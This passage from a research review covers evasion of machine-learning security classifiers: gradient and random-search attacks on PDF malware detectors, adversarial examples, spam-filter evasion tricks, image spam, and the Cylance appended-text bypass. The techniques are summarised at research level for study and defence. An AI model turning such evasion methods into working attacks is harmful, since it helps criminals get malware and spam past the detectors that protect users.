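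The surrogate didn't have to be accurate either. When the attacker trained it on other files, it classified only 61% of PDFrate's training collection correctly, and it labeled more than a quarter of the 100 unaltered attack files as legitimate. The gradient attack still lowered the attack files' PDFrate scores, but it was less effective against PDFrate than against the surrogate. It pushed every file far into the surrogate's legitimate region, while the votes of PDFrate's trees remained split. Most of the median scores in the table would fall in the "uncertain" range of Smutz and Stavrou's later rule.

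Smutz and Stavrou had also proposed adding simulated attacks to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov reproduced this defence on their own copy of the detector. It worked when the later attack matched the simulated one, but accuracy fell below 10% when the attack was different. Retraining on the new attack restored the defence, just as retraining spam filters on padded mail had made them effective again against the same list of words.

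They also found that an attack that works on feature values can fail in an actual document. Smutz and Stavrou had simulated an attack that altered the most important features one after another. It fooled the detector when the researchers edited the feature values directly, but was ineffective when they built the corresponding files. Only five of the ten most important features could be changed, and changing each one affected other features. For example, a longer author name makes the whole file larger and shifts the positions of other objects.

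### Search without gradients

Both groups had assumed that attackers could only add content. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, dropped this restriction and did not need a gradient. Their program randomly inserts, deletes or replaces objects in a malicious file, using material from three legitimate documents. It opens each variant in an isolated computer to check that it still shows the original malicious behaviour, and gets a score from the classifier. It keeps promising variants and changes them further, for up to 20 generations of 48 variants.

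The experiment used 500 malicious files to attack Hidost and an offline copy of PDFrate. For each detector, the program found a version of every file that evaded detection and still worked, taking about a week for PDFrate and two days for Hidost. The Hidost model was the RBF support vector machine from the 2013 report, so this result contradicts the claim that it was almost immune.

A single change was enough to evade PDFrate for 162 of the files. In one case, adding ordinary pages lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.43. The most influential feature was the number of fonts. Most malware in the training data contained no text and so no fonts, but an exploit works just as well in a file with fonts. The detector had learned an accidental property of the malware collected so far. Both detectors also treated some parts of a file as signs of an attack even though the attack didn't need them, which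 is why allowing deletions helped the attacker.

Xu and colleagues started with 10,980 files and kept only those whose network activity they could reproduce, that survived repacking, and that both detectors recognised as malware, so the final 500 were not a random sample. At the last stage, Hidost recognised only 502 of the 1,384 working files, even though nobody had disguised them yet. The attacker also needed many scores from a detector that didn't change during the attack. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) later described a program that evaded the same two detectors in every test without using their scores.

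In *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* (2013), Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto hid malicious content in a legitimate document instead of making a malicious document look legitimate. They called this reverse mimicry and demonstrated it on several detectors. Because most of the file remains ordinary, its overall structure gives a detector little evidence of the attack.

In 2019 Maiorca and colleagues still considered the detection of PDF malware far from solved. However, the files used by Xu and colleagues exploited flaws published in 2007 and 2009, and the detectors were trained on files collected no later than 2012. These experiments refute claims about particular models and assumptions, but they don't measure the robustness of malware detectors in use in 2026, which may examine other features or run a suspicious file before classifying it.

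### Least change and greatest confidence

While Biggio and colleagues were studying malware, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what deep neural networks learn from pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they looked for the smallest change that would make a network label a picture differently. The changes they found were almost imperceptible, although according to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group had expected visible changes to the background or the objects. Such altered inputs became known as adversarial examples.

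The two groups independently found that one can fool a trained classifier by optimising its input. They set the problem up in opposite ways:

Szegedy and colleagues: minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Biggio and colleagues: minimise g(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

where x′ is the altered input and f gives the classifier's label. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to learn how unstable the network was, so they looked for the nearest input with another label. An attacker who can afford a certain amount of change has no reason to stop at the boundary.

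In the four-word spam filter, adding "meeting" and "thesis" lowers the score to 2.4, just under the threshold of 2.5. If the spammer chose these words using a surrogate and the real weight of "meeting" is −1.3 instead of −1.5, the message scores 2.6 and the filter blocks it. Also adding "agenda", which has a weight of −1.5, lowers the score to 1.1 and leaves a margin for such errors.

Biggio and Roli conclude that adversarial examples with the smallest possible change are suitable for studying sensitivity but not for evaluating security, because they give guarantees only for an average amount of change. This goes too far when the attacker knows the classifier and the searches for the smallest change and for the most confident attack are both exact. An attacker limited to a change of ε can then evade the classifier on every input that needs a change of at most ε, and on no others, so the smallest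 changes yield the same security evaluation curve. The case for confident attacks is stronger when the attacker relies on a surrogate classifier, the defender might move the threshold, or the search for the smallest change is unreliable. Biggio and Roli cite later work by Carlini and Wagner, who used high-confidence attacks to break defences that had resisted smaller changes.

### The dispute over the starting date

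Biggio and Roli date the study of adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few chosen words could defeat a linear spam filter. Lowd and Meek followed a year later. Researchers held a workshop on machine learning in adversarial settings in 2007, and a yearly workshop on AI and security reached its tenth meeting in 2017. The discovery of adversarial examples drew so much attention that many later papers treated it as the start of the field, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. They also point out that the 2013 paper had already used surrogate models and repeated gradient steps with a limit on the total change, both of which later researchers rediscovered.

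Both men co-wrote that paper, so they had an interest in the earlier date, but the published record supports them on these points and even allows a date before 2004. In 2002, Wagner and Soto found sequences of system calls that a trained anomaly detector accepted, although they treated this as a problem in computer security, not machine learning. Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, leave the date open because it depends on the definition. They give 2013 for attacks on convolutional image networks and cite Biggio and Roli for 2004.

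There are still good reasons to think deep networks posed a new problem. Spam filters and malware detectors always had opponents, and nobody was surprised that an attacker could mislead them with chosen words or objects. Szegedy and colleagues studied networks that classified ordinary pictures, and people could hardly see the changes that fooled these networks. Any reader can notice the extra words in a padded spam message.

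The networks also learn their own features, which can be a weakness. Biggio and Roli describe an experiment on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which used a deep network to extract features from pictures and a support vector machine to recognise 28 kinds of object from them. As a defence, the researchers rejected pictures whose features were far from those of the training pictures. This helped only against small changes to the pictures. Larger changes could give a picture of a laundry detergent the features of a cup while it still looked nothing like one, so no classifier using those features could tell it from a real cup. Biggio and Roli conclude that the remedy has to include retraining or redesigning the network's deeper layers.

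## What attackers of deployed filters have been seen to do

The people who evaded PDFrate and Hidost were researchers. To find out what spammers and other criminals do, researchers have studied old spam, reports from security companies and inputs that gave working detectors trouble. These records contain many evasion attempts, most of them simple, but they leave out any that succeeded unnoticed.

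### A year of spam in one archive

Fawcett (2003), in *"In Vivo" Spam Filtering*, examined an archive of the spam that Paul Wouters of Xtended Internet received in 2002, about 146 messages a week. Fawcett compared each selected term's weekly count with its average. He recorded a burst when a term appeared more than four times in a week and the difference from its average was statistically significant at the 1% level.

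Words such as "free" and "click" kept returning through the year. "Nigeria", "lagos", "assistance" and "beneficiary" all burst in week 18, and "christmas" burst late in the year. Some single bursts may be due to chance, since testing a term at the 1% level every week for 52 weeks gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for four related words bursting in the same week.

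Many of these changes had little to do with filters. The Nigerian messages, which asked for help moving money out of a bank account, declined quickly after police arrested the people responsible, although imitators continued. In April 2003 a lot of spam advertised playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", but it soon declined too. Someone looking only at word counts might have attributed both declines to filters.

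Fawcett gives examples of evasion but no counts. Once filters checked for "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or put HTML comments in the middle of words, which changed the filter's input but were invisible to the reader. Some filters then removed this clutter and treated it as further evidence of spam. Spammers were also adding common English words to their messages, a year before Wittel and Wu tested that attack in the laboratory.

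He also warned that the archives may contain more spam than an ordinary user gets, because their owners ran whole sites and some deliberately set up addresses to attract spam. In one archive, the volume dropped sharply in mid-2002 because the owner had deleted a number of old mail accounts.

### Tricks that disappeared and tricks that stayed

Pu and Webb (2006), in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, tracked individual tricks over several years by running one release of SpamAssassin over a large archive and counting how often each test fired. Spammers gave up some tricks, which Pu and Webb called extinct, while other tricks continued to coexist with filters that could detect them. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, formally defined these patterns and repeated the study on 169,274 messages they had collected over five years.

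In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) used Pu and Webb's archive, which by then held 2,223,353 messages caught by spam traps between 1998 and 2010. A spam trap is an address that exists only to attract spam. They ran every message through six versions of SpamAssassin released between 2002 and 2009, using only the rules that examine a message's content. This let them compare how common a trick was before and after SpamAssassin began to detect it. The table gives some of the largest changes.

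| Sign of spam | First detected | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |
| Sending computer named like a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |

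Most tricks became rarer after a filter release that detected them. Each release's new rules matched the most spam around the year it came out and fewer messages later, except for the newest release. Of the six releases, the one from January 2007 was the best match for over 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Calais Guerra and colleagues took this as a sign that spammers drop tactics when they notice that a filter detects them.

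The same pattern could appear even if no spammer ever reacted. If tricks rise and fall in popularity on their own, and SpamAssassin's developers write a rule once a trick is common, most rules will arrive near the trick's peak, and the trick will then decline whatever the rule does. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that the developers mainly wrote rules for kinds of spam that made up at least a tenth of the total. Separating the two explanations would require following equally common tricks that the developers had left alone.

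Spammers used to break up words with HTML code, a trick that began to decline at the end of 2003. Pu and Webb attributed the decline to better filters, and Calais Guerra and colleagues considered that explanation confirmed because SpamAssassin first included rules for the trick in 2004. But that release came out in June, about six months after the decline began, so it didn't cause the decline, though other filters may have.

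Some of the signs that became more common come from how spam is sent, not from attempts to disguise it. If mail comes from a computer with a name typical of a home connection, a spammer has probably hijacked that computer and can't easily give it a less suspicious name. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues argue that filtering itself pushes spammers towards networks of hijacked machines, because they have to send ever more mail to maintain their profits. If a filter improves from catching 90% of a campaign to catching 99%, the spammer can restore the number of delivered messages by sending ten times as many. The game models leave out this option, since their spammer can only edit the message or give up.

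Calais Guerra and colleagues also found old and new spam side by side in every year. They grouped the messages by which releases detected them. Even the 2002 rules caught more than half of one group, which made up about 41% of the archive and still accounted for about a fifth of current spam at the end of the period. The first three releases caught almost none of another group. The last two caught at least 99% of it, yet it remained close to half of all spam. They concluded that a filter faces many senders at different stages of development, some of whom may be using old software, and that a filter tuned only to the newest tricks may let the old ones back in.

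Calais Guerra and colleagues describe an earlier and much smaller study in which Sullivan (2004) applied SpamAssassin to 2,500 spam messages and reduced the results to two dimensions. One dimension, which did not change over time, captured 70% of the information, and the other, which did, captured 16%. Sullivan called the volatility of spam a myth. The two studies can be reconciled, since spammers can keep inventing tricks while most of their mail stays much the same.

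A spam trap records what spammers sent, whether or not a filter would have let it through. It misses senders careful enough to avoid trap addresses. The studies of the archive are also not independent of one another. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu) again used the Spam Archive, which had grown to 5.1 million messages by 2013.

### From misspelt words to noisy pictures

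Between 2005 and 2007, many spammers stopped disguising words and instead sent pictures of them, which filters that score text could not read. In *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006) described this trick as very recent and proposed analysing the text in the pictures as well.

Security companies tracked how fast image spam spread. *Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam* (2006) gives IronPort's figures, and techpartner.news' *The end of image spam* (2007) gives Marshal's.

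| Period | Image spam as a share of all spam | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1% | IronPort |
| July 2006 | 21% | IronPort |
| First quarter of 2007 | 40% (peak) | Marshal |
| Week ending 20 May 2007 | 15.6% | Marshal |

The exact figures deserve some caution because the companies probably saw different mail and both sold protection against spam, but other accounts agree that the share rose. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* reports that it grew from 10% to 35% during 2006. Virus Bulletin's *The medium or the message?* (2006) put it at 30–40% late that year and reported that detection rates had fallen further.

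Spammers disguised the pictures almost from the start. By July 2006 their software was varying the size, colours, background and fonts so that each copy looked like a new message to a filter. Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) describes a block of random pixels in one corner, which changed the picture's hash, a short fingerprint that a filter can use to recognise exact copies. As filters adapted, spammers turned to animated pictures, which were first catalogued in August 2006.

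Some filters used character recognition to read the text in pictures, and spammers obscured the text to defeat them. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007), in *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection*, reported that most image spam did this. They proposed treating the obscuring itself as evidence of spam, much as earlier filters had treated stray punctuation. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, assessed how well SpamAssassin handled such pictures. Near-duplicate detection used ordinary filters to catch some of the pictures and then looked for others that resembled them, so a few random pixels made little difference.

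Spammers' use of misspellings, pictures and obscured pictures therefore overlapped, and they were varying their pictures while the share of image spam was still rising. Some spammers chose fonts that character recognition could not decipher, and Virus Bulletin assumed that they gave this up because recipients couldn't read the fonts either. The disguise probably made the spam less effective, a loss that laboratory experiments with 500 added words did not take into account.

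Nobody established why image spam then declined. Marshal's director of product management named better filters as a possible reason, but said it was hard to tell whether the technique was finished. The drop could also have happened because a few large senders changed their methods.

Most of the people who used these disguises needed little skill, because a few programmers could work out a disguise and put it in a tool for everyone else. In *A Survey of Modern Spam Tools*, Henry Stern (2008) traced three generations of the most popular sending software. The early tools sent fixed messages through badly configured machines, while the later ones used purpose-built malware to generate subtly altered messages on a massive scale. He ended by describing a campaign that used randomisation to get past content filters.

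### Why intruders rarely met a learned detector

Field evidence on intrusion detection is scarce for a different reason. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) observed that researchers had published a great many anomaly detectors based on machine learning, but operators of real networks hardly used them. Sommer and Paxson attributed this to the nature of the task. Machine learning is good at recognising more of what it has already seen, which suits spam filtering because examples of spam are plentiful, but an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks of which it has no examples.

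Errors also create a lot of work for the operator. On a network with a million connections a day, a detector that flags just 0.1% of the harmless ones produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. Each alarm shows only that a connection is unusual, so the operator has to work out whether it is harmful. Normal traffic varies so much, even within one network, that unusual connections are common. Sommer and Paxson added that researchers lacked good public data for testing their detectors.

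They did not consider evasion a high priority. They thought that exploiting the details of a particular learning system takes time and expertise, while most intruders attack whatever vulnerable machines they can find. They therefore judged the risk of a sophisticated evasion attack to be small in many networks. This was an informed opinion about attackers, and they offered no measurements to support it.

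If they were right about deployment, the mimicry attack on pH and the blending attacks on PAYL exposed flaws in designs that few networks depended on. A lack of reports of criminals using such attacks would also prove little, because criminals would have had few such detectors to evade. The fragmented web requests of 1998 seem more relevant in practice, since they got past products that organisations were buying.

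### Harmless text in malicious files

Learned malware detectors became widely sold products, and in July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber published a way to evade one of them, CylancePROTECT, which used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. The researchers found that it gave special treatment to files associated with one harmless program. When they appended text from that program to known malware, without rewriting the malware itself, the classifier accepted most of the files. This was a good-word attack on programs instead of mail.

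SecurityWeek reported a claimed success rate of over 83% on 384 malicious files. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a rate of about 85%, and 50% from the vendor's own tests. It doesn't explain the difference, but concludes that an attack would take little effort at either rate.

The vendor, BlackBerry Cylance (2019), acknowledged the flaw but disputed that it was a universal bypass, saying that the method got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The objection to "universal" is fair, because another layer of protection may still catch a file that the classifier accepts. But it doesn't apply to the finding that the classifier itself was easy to mislead.

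Within days of the disclosure, the vendor had corrected the scoring done on its own servers and begun to update customers' machines. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the company later asked SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, to examine the fix. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published text from working, but thought an attacker could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features.

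This is good evidence that a simple addition could evade a commercial classifier, but not that criminals did so, because researchers found and tested the method. Finding the right text took careful study of the model, but once it was found, an unsophisticated attacker could have used it on any program, according to the notice.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that "abundant real-world evidence" suggested attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners had therefore not prioritised defences against sophisticated attacks. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

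They then obtained data from a security company's working detector of phishing websites, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They looked closely at a small part of the rest and found techniques that had been known for decades. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* comes with screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

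*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) reports that security companies had begun to use detectors of this kind that check whether a page looks like the site of a well-known brand. If such a detector identifies the brand by its logo, a phisher can try altering or removing the logo, which takes no knowledge of the model.

However, the sample is poorly suited to finding gradient attacks. It consists of pages that the detector scored close to the boundary, whereas the attack that Biggio and colleagues designed in 2013 pushes the score as far past the boundary as possible. The detector would have classified a phishing page disguised that way as legitimate with high confidence, and nobody would have sent it to an expert. A finished page also doesn't show how its maker chose the changes. A phisher who calculated which part of a picture to blur could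 produce the same page as one who guessed.

Facebook's spam detection works in layers. The early layers stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the system combines evidence from several layers and doesn't respond immediately, a spammer can't easily tell which change affected the result. The theory of query complexity, by contrast, assumes a clear answer to every query. This explains why a real attacker might not bother with a precise method, but it doesn't show what Facebook's attackers do.

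The last case was a public contest in 2021, in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the number of queries alone is a bad measure of an attacker's effort, because it leaves out the time people spend. The result shows that people with relevant experience can evade a detector without computing gradients, although these were contestants rather than criminals.

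Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They counted 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and that covered only expenses. This supports their complaint that researchers neglect attackers' budgets. They were more careful about the claim in their title than its wording suggests, and their conference slides end with the admission "We cannot prove it (yet)".

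Later papers have repeated the claim without adding observations of their own. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites it in arguing that most published attacks would fail in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) does the same, and adds that an intruder has no access to a deployed detector's gradients and usually no way to query it. It considers changes made without any knowledge of the model to be the most practical attack. Lack of access does not always prevent a gradient-based attack, since Šrndić and Laskov lowered PDFrate's scores by following the gradient of a surrogate model.

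An attacker may also find the same weaknesses without a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an adversary who follows the same search as the paper's gradient attack but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best. The gradient mainly saves trials by identifying the changes that matter most. Xu and colleagues had already evaded PDF detectors with random changes in 2016. A test with gradients can therefore reveal a flaw that real attackers might find by simpler methods.
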